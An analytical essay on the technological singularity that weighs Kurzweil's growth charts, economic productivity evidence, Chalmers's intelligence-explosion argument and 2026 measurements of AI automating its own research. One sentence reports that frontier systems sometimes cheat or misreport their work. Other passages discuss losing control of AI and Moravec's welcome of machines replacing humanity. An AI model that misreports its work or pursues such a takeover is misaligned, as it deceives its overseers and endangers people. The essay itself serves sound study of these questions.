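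Kurzweil also applies the idea to progress in general. In a talk for the online magazine Edge, he said that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate when the century began, almost a thousand times as much as the twentieth. Crediting each of the ten decades with the rate it reaches at its end gives roughly the same figure, 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800 years. With either calculation, the twenty-first century would bring about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth, because ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024. The weak part of the claim is the unit, since nobody has said how to measure a year of progress.

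Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, argues that Kurzweil's reasoning becomes absurd if taken literally. In Bess's summary, the next doubling takes fourteen years, the one after that seven, "and so on". If the times kept halving from 2000 onwards, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. That would be hyperbolic growth, but Kurzweil's rule that the rate of progress doubles every decade gives only exponential growth. Under that rule, successive blocks of twenty years' progress at the 2000 rate would take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The first two times look like a halving, but the later ones shrink more slowly and their sum has no limit, so the rule doesn't imply infinite progress by any date, though it may still be false.

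He is more open to criticism when he speaks of the "knee" of the curve, where slow growth seems to turn into an explosion, and places the present near it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that exponential curves have no knee. Wherever the plot ends, the last doubling makes up half the height, so people who plotted the same curve in 1900 or 2100 would see the same bend near the right-hand edge.

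Kurzweil could answer that he means the point where growth becomes large enough to matter to people. The date then depends on a threshold he chose, which for 2045 is machine intelligence a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. If capacity doubles every year, a threshold of a million would bring the singularity forward by ten years, though neither number has much to do with whether people could cope.

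### The chart of milestones

To show that the law is much older than computers, Kurzweil drew a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It runs from the origin of life through the first mammals, spoken language, agriculture and printing to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, because the gaps between events shrink roughly in proportion to how long ago the events happened.

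In The Technium, his online book in progress, Kevin Kelly objected that the chart's horizontal axis counts back from the present, so the point where events pile up without limit is always "just about now". The blogger Kevin Drum had made the same point in September 2005 by extending the line to the year in which he was writing. He thought that if the chart was right, the singularity should have been imminent instead of forty years away.

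Kelly goes slightly too far when he says that any chart of this type will show a singularity at time zero. If one milestone had occurred every hundred years, the line would be flat. The slope therefore contains some information about the events on the list, but the date where they converge comes from the choice of axis.

The chart would look almost the same with its zero point at 2005 or 2045. Moving the zero point by forty years changes the plotted time to an event a million years ago by 0.004 per cent, and to an event a thousand years ago by 4 per cent. Only the last few points would move noticeably, and Kurzweil's line ends about thirty years before he published it.

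Kurzweil replied to Drum by email that one can't validly extend a chart with two logarithmic axes, and that projecting a trend requires a linear time axis. He is right, but that means the chart can't support his date. His reply to Kelly the next year, *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006), only repeated that the word "singularity" doesn't imply a literal infinity, so it didn't answer Kelly's objection to the chart.

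A second objection is that the slope depends on which events are listed. Kurzweil's chart counts mammals as one event, but the computer and the personal computer as two. Someone who divided the distant past as finely as the recent past, or grouped the twentieth century's inventions under "electronics", would get a much gentler slope.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil responded to the criticism that he had picked events to suit his theory. He plotted fifteen lists of key events compiled by other people, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's cosmic calendar. The points scatter more than on his own chart, but the trend is the same, which is good evidence against the criticism.

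The downward slope in the fifteen lists doesn't show that the acceleration is real, because the lists share a bias. Their compilers all lived in or near the late twentieth century, knew far more about recent times than about the Stone Age, and used recent inventions every day. Anyone who remembers the past in this way will list a few events from the last century, a few from the last thousand years and a few from the last million, and the line will slope down towards that person's own lifetime. A better test would use lists from different centuries. If compilers in 1750 and 1900 also listed more events close to their own time, the slope would come largely from how people remember the past.

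Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts with S-curves, took the lists seriously and drew the opposite conclusion. He accuses Kurzweil of mistaking the first half of a logistic curve for an exponential one. In 2021 he checked the exponential trend against events. If the trend had held, the previous twenty years should have brought five milestones as important as the transistor, nuclear energy, the discovery of DNA's structure or the internet, but he found none. He wrote before AI systems began to solve open mathematical problems, which a list drawn up now would surely include. But that adds only one milestone, or perhaps two, and the trend required more than five. Modis also has to judge which events are important enough to count, so his result is open to the same doubts as Kurzweil's chart.

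Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology follows an S-curve. As Fisher and Severini describe his view, progress as a whole is "a cascade of S-curves", in which a new technology takes over as the old one levels off. Computing has fitted this pattern so far. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014, through the eras of vacuum tubes, transistors and microchips. When gains in the speed of individual chips slowed, engineers used many chips in parallel.

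Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, objects that Kurzweil neglects the physical and energy limits that could halt the growth. Computing's history suggests that it is still far from those limits. By Nordhaus's figures, the early computer ENIAC used about 55 watts for each operation per second, while a desktop machine now gets ten trillion operations per second from 75 watts. Still, the cascade of S-curves only describes what has happened. It gives no reason why the next curve must arrive on time, and the series can itself level off.

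### The economic record

If technology in general were accelerating, people should be producing more and more with the same effort. Economic data are a useful check on the milestone charts because statisticians did not collect them to prove anything about the singularity.

Estimates of world economic output show acceleration over the very long run. Robin Hanson fitted curves to these estimates for the last two million years and found a series of exponential "growth modes". In his rounded figures, output doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. The growth rate was fairly steady within each mode, and almost all the acceleration happened during the two transitions.

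This differs from von Foerster's smooth hyperbola and leads to a different forecast. The first transition made growth about 280 times as fast, and the second about 60 times. If a third transition were similar, the world economy would double every few weeks or months. Hanson thinks his data support this only weakly, and two transitions are very few to generalise from. Nobody recorded output in the Stone Age, so the early figures depend on guesses about population and living standards. But his modes explain how growth could look steady for a lifetime and then change drastically, whereas on a hyperbola people would see the change coming.

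The last fifty years look much less like acceleration. Economists measure technological progress by the growth of total factor productivity, which is the output growth left after subtracting the growth of labour and capital. In Nordhaus's decade-by-decade figures for the United States, which start in 1890 and draw partly on data from the economist Robert Gordon, this growth rose to a peak in the 1950s, slowed sharply after 1970, and averaged 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014. If the rate of progress had doubled every decade, as Kurzweil says it does, it would have been about twenty times as high in 2014 as in 1970.

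Gordon's explanation for the slowdown, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), is that the great inventions of the century after 1870 could happen only once. Electric light, running water and the car changed nearly every part of daily life. Travel went from the speed of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958 and has hardly become faster since. Computers, he argues, changed a narrower range of things, mainly communication, entertainment and office work. Other economists find that new ideas take more and more research to produce. Gordon's account of the slowdown is convincing, but his forecast that it will continue depends on AI's effects staying within the same narrow range.

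Nordhaus designed tests for the opposite possibility. He argues that cheap computing doesn't necessarily speed up the economy, because people still need things computers can't produce, such as food. The effect depends on how easily information technology can replace everything else, above all human labour, which economists measure as an elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, labour remains a bottleneck, and even enormous improvements in computing eventually stop mattering. If it is above 1, machines take over a growing share of the work and produce more machines, so growth keeps rising without limit.

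In one simulation he holds labour constant, lets information capital improve by 10 per cent a year and sets the elasticity of substitution at 1.25. Growth becomes explosive after about seventy years. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, stresses that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes. The acceleration comes entirely from substitution. Wages also rise by 200 per cent a year in year 80, because workers receive a tiny share of a huge total.

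Nordhaus then applied six tests to American data. Three were negative. Productivity growth had not risen, and the stock of capital had not grown faster than output. He also checked whether official statistics were missing a boom in information technology. Such a boom should have raised productivity in the industries that use the technology, but he found no broad sign of this. The test of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital was ambiguous, because the estimates were too close to 1 to tell whether the true value was above or below it.

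The other two tests were weakly positive. Capital's share of national income had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, and software and other information capital made up a growing share of all capital. Nordhaus defines the singularity as the point where the economy grows by more than 20 per cent a year, which in his model happens when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. At the pace he measured, capital would reach that share in about 2100, give or take twenty years. Based on the growth in information capital's share, the singularity would be more than a century away.

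The four negative or ambiguous results are solid evidence that an economic singularity was not already under way in 2014. The projected dates are much less reliable. Nordhaus calculated them by extending the share of capital in a straight line, which he calls a primitive exercise, although his model predicts the change will speed up. His data series also end between 2012 and 2015, years before companies had AI that could write software or do research. He hoped economists would keep updating the tests, and the same figures for the years since 2022 would now be useful.

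A few years of faster productivity growth, however, would not show a lasting acceleration. Output per hour in the United States grew by about 3 per cent a year from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, as firms learned to use computers and the internet, and then slowed to roughly half that rate. An AI boom would have to last longer than that one, with growth continuing to speed up, before economists could tell from productivity figures whether it was a lasting acceleration or another temporary rise.

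Nordhaus also explains why AI might depart from the pattern his tests describe. Steam and electricity multiplied human work, while AI could replace the intelligence that people contribute to it. In his example, an airline that goes from two pilots to one doubles each pilot's productivity, but output per pilot has no limit once the aircraft flies itself. So far, people have found new tasks as fast as machines took over the old ones. If machines also took over the job of automating tasks, they could take over tasks faster than people found new ones, and a century of steady growth would be little help in predicting what came next.

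## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Good went from an ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion in one sentence, and wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chalmers split that step into premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The argument runs:

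1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive within a few centuries.

These time limits are generous, so the argument could succeed even if Kurzweil's dates are badly wrong. Each step also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or an effective ban would be a defeater. The definition has to be this narrow because, if it covered everything that might prevent a singularity, the argument would prove only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

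### The three premises

Chalmers offers two reasons to expect AI. The first is that the brain is, in his view, a machine. If people can eventually simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, they can simulate a brain, and the result would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Engineers can plan ahead, so they should be able to produce it much faster.

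Philosophers had attacked such reasoning for decades. Roger Penrose argued that human thought depends on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce, and John Searle argued that a simulated brain might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers replies that if Penrose is right, engineers could build machines that use the same quantum processes. He sets Searle's objection aside by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that acts superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it understands what it is doing.

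The first premise looks much more likely to be true in late 2026 than it did in 2010. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could complete only tasks that took experts seconds. The same systems sometimes cheat, misreport their work or fail. GPT-6, for example, can't solve some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can. Whether AI in Chalmers's sense already exists therefore depends on how one weighs the strengths against the gaps. But the premise requires only that such AI arrive within centuries, and it would now take a very strong argument to show that the gaps will last that long.

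Expectations have changed since older surveys. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites a 2016 survey in which the median AI researcher gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving within 40 years. In another survey from that period, the most-cited researchers gave it an even chance by 2050. Thorstad says only a "nontrivial minority" of researchers accept the singularity hypothesis. Those surveys are out of date because the respondents had not seen AI write most of the code at the companies that build it.

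Chalmers's case for the second premise depends on how people make the first AI. If they use an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve, a better machine will soon follow. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce cleverer children. Brain simulation isn't extendible either, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's systems came from machine learning, so this premise has held up well too. It would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped close to the highest possible intelligence, though a critic could still claim that it did.

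The explosion comes from the third premise. Suppose the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, and can therefore design a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than any they could have designed. The new machine can do the same, and so on. After *n* rounds, intelligence has multiplied by 1.1<sup>*n*</sup>, which passes 100 in the forty-ninth round.

The weak point is the word "therefore", which relies on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. In his example of how this could fail, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence makes possible a further gain of only 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even if that series went on for ever, the total gain would be about 21 per cent.

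The thesis only has to hold for one type of machine that people can build, and only until superintelligence arrives. His argument also works without a single quantity called intelligence. Any "self-amplifying" capacity will do, such as programming ability, provided that better programmers can write programs that are better still at programming. The chain of improvements could then start below the human level, with a system that is poor at most things but good enough at improving itself. But people care about such a chain mainly for its effects on other abilities, such as doing science or making peace, and those would improve only if they are correlated with programming ability.

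### What could break the chain

Chalmers groups the possible obstacles by which part of the argument they undermine. Structural obstacles prevent any capacity from amplifying itself, for instance because returns diminish. Correlation obstacles confine the explosion to abilities that matter little to anyone. Manifestation obstacles, the defeaters, are either situational, such as disasters and shortages of energy or money, or motivational, where people or machines choose not to build a successor or prevent others from doing so.

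He considers motivational defeaters the most likely. People might lose their nerve as the event approaches, and an AI+ might be intelligent enough to see that a more powerful successor is not in its interests. When he raised the subject at West Point, the United States military academy, cadets and staff generally agreed that their government would not block such research, because a foreign power might then get there first. In 2026, the motives mostly favour going ahead. According to Chan and colleagues, the leading AI companies are trying to automate their own research, while spending more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

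Chalmers thought the proportionality thesis was the most promising place for an opponent to attack. In his 2012 reply to his commentators, he expressed "a mild disappointment" that none of them had concentrated on it.

Thorstad later directed almost all his criticism at the assumptions about growth. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. Chalmers had supported the thesis with one example, in which a small advantage in design ability over the average person let Alan Turing design a computer, while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that the example covers only the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a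 computer, so the example doesn't connect intelligence with design ability. If Chalmers speaks only of design ability instead, he has to explain what Turing's computers could design.

Thorstad is right about this. One anecdote from the 1940s is no evidence that the thesis would hold for forty-nine rounds, so a defender of the argument has to find evidence elsewhere.

Thorstad thinks an intelligence explosion is such an extraordinary claim that it starts with a very low probability and needs many excellent reasons to raise it. If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a model in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

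That burden is heavier for Bostrom than for Chalmers, who allows decades. Growth on this scale is also less unusual in AI than elsewhere. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or by half about every nine months. Gains in efficiency are not the same as gains in intelligence, and companies were greatly expanding their staff and budgets over the same period, so Thorstad can still ask why such growth would continue without that expansion. But predicted thousandfold growth is, by itself, a poor reason for scepticism in this field.

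### Harder ideas, more researchers

Thorstad's best evidence is that ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) found a similar decline behind Moore's law. Chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, so the industry had to put about eighteen times as much effort into research to keep up the pace.

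As Thorstad says, using machines as researchers doesn't make the remaining discoveries any easier. But it can greatly increase the number of researchers. If these machines find a way to run their own software on half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

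*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) expresses this as a single number, here called *q*: the number of times software doubles in capability for each doubling of the total research effort so far. If AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/*q*</sup>/2 times as long as the previous one. Progress therefore speeds up if *q* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If *q* is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the next ones take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days. If *q* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last.

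The research group Epoch had already estimated *q* for several fields, using mostly gains in efficiency and counts of researchers.

| Field | Central estimate of *q* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant to modern AI. They then raise the estimate to account for gains that efficiency figures miss, such as new abilities, and arrive at a best guess of roughly 1 to 4. A later analysis by Ho and Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues use, gives central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If *q* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

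The same arithmetic makes Bloom's figure look less damaging. In those 43 years chips doubled about 21 times, while effort rose eighteen-fold, which is only about four doublings, so *q* for chips was around 5. If chips had designed their successors without needing people, factories or money, that would have been more than enough for an explosion, because research productivity fell far too slowly to cancel the gains.

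It also affects Thorstad's argument against Bostrom. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each additional unit of intelligence. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence *I* and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. Bostrom got hyperbolic growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, which makes the rate proportional to *I*<sup>2</sup>. He justified this assumption with the example of a system that doubles every eighteen months under constant effort, roughly in line with Moore's law.

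Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant but rose eighteen-fold, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. He is right about the effort, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Recalcitrance is the effort needed per unit, whereas Bloom's figure is for the effort needed per doubling. A doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, for eighteen times the effort, so each added transistor took far less effort. If intelligence kept pace with hardware, the correction would lower Bostrom's exponent from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives a hyperbola. Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his separate claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware.

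Thorstad does better against Bostrom's other reasons. Bostrom suggested that a young AI could improve quickly by reading the whole Library of Congress, or that a programmer might find one missing insight that leads straight to superintelligence. Thorstad answers that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that there is no evidence to support the hope of a missing insight. Companies have since trained language models on a large part of the internet. The models became much more capable, but reading alone didn't set off an intelligence explosion.

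The estimates of *q* are uncertain. For computer vision, the plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. Counting the people who publish papers is a rough way to measure research effort. Computing budgets also grew enormously over the same period, and an explosion in software alone would not have that extra hardware. If the hardware produced part of the progress, researchers produced less of it than *q* implies.

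### Bottlenecks and the dispute over computing power

The slowest necessary part of a process limits how fast the whole can run. In an example Thorstad takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, machines speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit and leave the rest unchanged, and the whole becomes at most ten times as fast. Thorstad thinks some step, such as mining materials or building a chip factory, is bound to be hard to speed up.

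Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up would still bring a decade of AI progress every year, even if the shape of the curve never changed. The slow tenth may also shrink as AI learns to do more of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI's efficiency separately from the range of tasks it can do. In the model, each 1 per cent advance in technology raises the research that a unit of computing power can do by *η* per cent and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do by *μ* per cent. Because research needs all the tasks, those left to humans eventually limit the gains from efficiency, and only a shrinking human share removes the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

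Cunningham and colleagues show how a bottleneck could produce a temporary spurt that looks like the start of an explosion. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress is rapid at first. But even if that process eventually needs no computing power at all, total efficiency only doubles, and any further gains must come from the other process.

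Researchers argue most about the computing power needed for experiments. A data centre could run many more AI systems doing research, but they might still have to wait for chips on which to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat this as a question about the elasticity of substitution, which Nordhaus used for labour and machines. If the elasticity is above 1, extra thought can make up for scarce computing power, for instance by choosing experiments better. If it is below 1, a software explosion would be possible only if each discovery made the next so much easier that human researchers alone could set one off. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

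To estimate the elasticity, they used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and measured how the ratio of computing power to staff changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, so thought and computing power were good substitutes. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the models they are meant to improve, it was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one can't be distinguished from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

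The answers differ so much because the largest models grew faster than computing power became cheaper. Relative to a researcher's salary, a fixed amount of computation cost less each year, but an experiment at the scale of the latest model cost more.

The data are too poor to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much computing as final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would matter only if the true ratio changed over time. In that case, both results could be wrong, especially the second.

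Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for experiments as well as for models, so progress in software could relieve the computing shortage that it creates. This depends on researchers being able to learn what they need from small experiments. If they have to test ideas at full scale, the shortage remains, because the same algorithms also make the largest model effectively larger, and a company still has enough computing power to run only the same number of full-scale experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, but methods that work at small scale may fail at the frontier. If they do, the computing bottleneck is the strongest reason to doubt a purely software explosion.

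Training data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will be too small to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers can train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. In biology, feedback is slower and more expensive, so an explosion might go much further in some subjects than in others.

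### Physical limits and misleading scales

No physical process grows for ever. Thorstad again uses Moore's law as a warning: the best transistors were only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, packing more of them together creates dangerous heat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars.

These limits will end any explosion, but the argument depends on how far above human intelligence they lie. Thorstad's examples concern chips, whereas a software explosion would use existing ones. Eth and Davidson see no good reason for the limit on what fixed hardware can do to lie just above the first AI able to replace human researchers. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden model the distance to that limit separately, because the returns to research alone don't determine how far progress can go.

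Ord warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would go enormously far beyond the human level. Silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data may each have a ceiling far below the physical limits of intelligence. The process could also stall because of some weakness in the AI that started it. An explosion might therefore end with a machine well above the human level but far from all-knowing.

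Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent, a claim few people would accept. He also cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement.

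Ord answers that whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess players use Elo ratings, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength. A player 400 points ahead of an opponent has odds of winning of about 10 to 1, and a player 800 points ahead has odds of about 100 to 1. A chess program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving exponentially when measured by its odds of winning.

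This weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it also means his opponents can't prove exponential growth in intelligence by choosing a convenient scale. Chalmers conceded that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. The best solution is to ask how a gain in AI affects the speed of AI research, which people can measure in months regardless of how they measure intelligence.

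### How short can a round become?

Even if returns are high enough, each round of improvement takes time. In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff imagined AI taking over the work that keeps computers getting faster. Suppose speed doubles every two years. When the researchers themselves run on the faster machines, they need only half as long for the next doubling, so the doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, and so on. The total is

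2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

After four years, the formula gives infinitely many doublings and an infinite speed.

Ord shows that the result comes from the shrinking intervals. Capability stays finite after any finite number of rounds that each add a finite amount, so a mathematical singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. The rounds have to shorten fast enough for their total length to be finite, and the gains have to add up without limit. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, the total is infinite and there is no singularity, even if capability grows enormously in each round. But if it takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years, there can be one, even with small and diminishing gains.

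Real rounds have a minimum length. Ord estimates that some loops, such as rewriting the tools and instructions around a model, take seconds. Designing a better training run takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print chips takes decades. The fast loops affect only a small part of the system and soon run out of improvements. Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take three months or more, so three months is a reasonable minimum to try in Solomonoff's example.

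| Doublings | Speed compared with the start | Years without a floor | Years with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 times | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 10 | About 1,000 times | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | About 1 million times | 4.000 | 7.75 |

The first four doublings take 3.75 years in both cases. After that, with the floor, every doubling takes three months, so growth is only exponential, though still very fast at sixteen-fold a year. Ord expects an explosion to go through similar phases: growth at the speed of human research, acceleration as AI shortens the rounds, much faster exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

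The floor rules out a mathematical singularity but does little to weaken Chalmers's argument, which never required infinite growth. At three months a round, his forty-nine rounds of 10 per cent would take about twelve years, well within the decades he allows. The floor is a bigger problem for forecasts in which software doubles every few days, because they require companies to improve a model without retraining it from the beginning, or to cut training time along with everything else. Eth and Davidson think both are possible, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either can go.

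### Measurements from 2026

AI companies began to publish figures on the feedback loop in 2026, but they measured different things. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's estimate that Claude, its AI model, led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from 1 per cent in March, with people supervising only at a high level. This is a measure of who does the work, and a large share doesn't imply a large speed-up. Even if the 26 per cent were a share of human working time and Claude did that work instantly, the remaining 74 per cent would limit the speed-up to about 1.35 times. The rise within five months is more striking than the level, because this limit disappears as the share approaches 100 per cent.

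Anthropic also reports that the AI share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Yet in August AI led only about a quarter of the work, presumably because people still decided what most of the code should do.

In a statement quoted by Chan and colleagues, Google says that AI plays some part in almost all of its work on code, technical design and research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". This shows how widely the staff use AI, but not how much faster their research has become.

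Better research judgement could ease the experimental bottleneck, because a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed and which next steps were worth taking. Such judgement could save computing power if it holds up at the scale of the leading models, where a wrong guess wastes the most.

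AI has also carried out small research projects from start to finish. One automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept and warn that systems that do well on benchmarks don't always make people more productive.

None of these figures alone is enough to determine whether the loop can sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate this by multiplying the strengths of its links: how much research improves algorithms, how much better algorithms improve AI, and how much better AI improves research. They estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.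 The actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, though it has risen lately.

A figure of 9 against a threshold of 15 puts *k* in Yudkowsky's chain reaction at about 0.6, so the chain dies out after multiplying the original gain by about 2.5. On this estimate, AI contributes to its own development, but people and new computing power still drive it.

Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. But crossing it would not guarantee that growth keeps accelerating. Ord points out that returns measured over a limited period can't show this, because they may fall later and the generation time may stop shrinking.

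The threshold is also uncertain. The 9 per cent comes from reported gains in engineers' productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much computing power companies spend on running AI researchers. Published estimates of how fast AI algorithms as a whole improve range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. For the same growth in research effort, the higher figure would almost double the estimated return to research, so the gap between 9 and 15 per cent is well within the margin of error.

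## The optimistic reading

People who welcome the singularity disagree about why. Some think a good outcome is likely. Others think the outcome would be good even if machines replaced humanity. A third group claims only that working towards it is the best policy, which a person can believe while thinking disaster is quite possible.

### Three kinds of optimism

Kurzweil thinks a good outcome is likely. Altman (2025) seems to agree, judging by the tone of *The Gentle Singularity*, which describes humanity as close to building superintelligence and life so far as "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman is trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it won't be. The calm of 2025 was weak evidence of a good outcome, because Altman himself placed superintelligence in the future, and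 ordinary life before its arrival is little guide to life afterwards.

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, held the second view. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. People would live off the machines' work for a while, then quietly fade away as the machines pursued their own projects. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, asked in a 1994 article whether robots would inherit the Earth, and answered, "Yes, but they will be our children."

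Moravec's argument depends mostly on comparing machines to children, and the comparison is shaky. Parents who make way for their children were going to die anyway, whereas a machine takeover might cut short the lives of people who had decades left. Children also undoubtedly have experiences, but machines might not. If they feel nothing, Moravec's future would be good for no one. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the phrase "Disneyland without children" for a civilisation full of technological marvels but without a single conscious being.

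The third view comes from the two Anthropic founders who have written most about AI's benefits. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a world in which "everything goes right" with AI, but doesn't predict it. He says people need hope as well as fear to motivate them. Clark said in his IMF lecture that the benefits depend on foresight and restraint. The day before, on a panel about AI and the world economy, he compared AI development to Formula 1 racing at night, perhaps without brakes, according to Kurtenbach's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026). Both men profit if investors and governments believe in the benefits, and Amodei admits that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they describe those benefits.

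### The argument and its first assumption

The optimists' main case has five premises:

1. Many great harms persist because people lack knowledge.
2. Superintelligence would supply the knowledge.
3. People would put it to use.
4. The gains would reach nearly everyone.
5. Humans would keep control of the machines or merge with them.

The first four can be partly true and still bring large benefits. A cure for half of all cancers would be a triumph, even if it reached poor countries ten years late. But losing control could wipe out every gain.

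A lack of knowledge explains some harms much better than others. Researchers don't yet understand what causes Alzheimer's disease. A polio vaccine has existed since 1955, but seventy years later war, distrust and weak health services still kept the virus circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Amodei puts yearly output per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and much of the technology that explains the gap is decades old.

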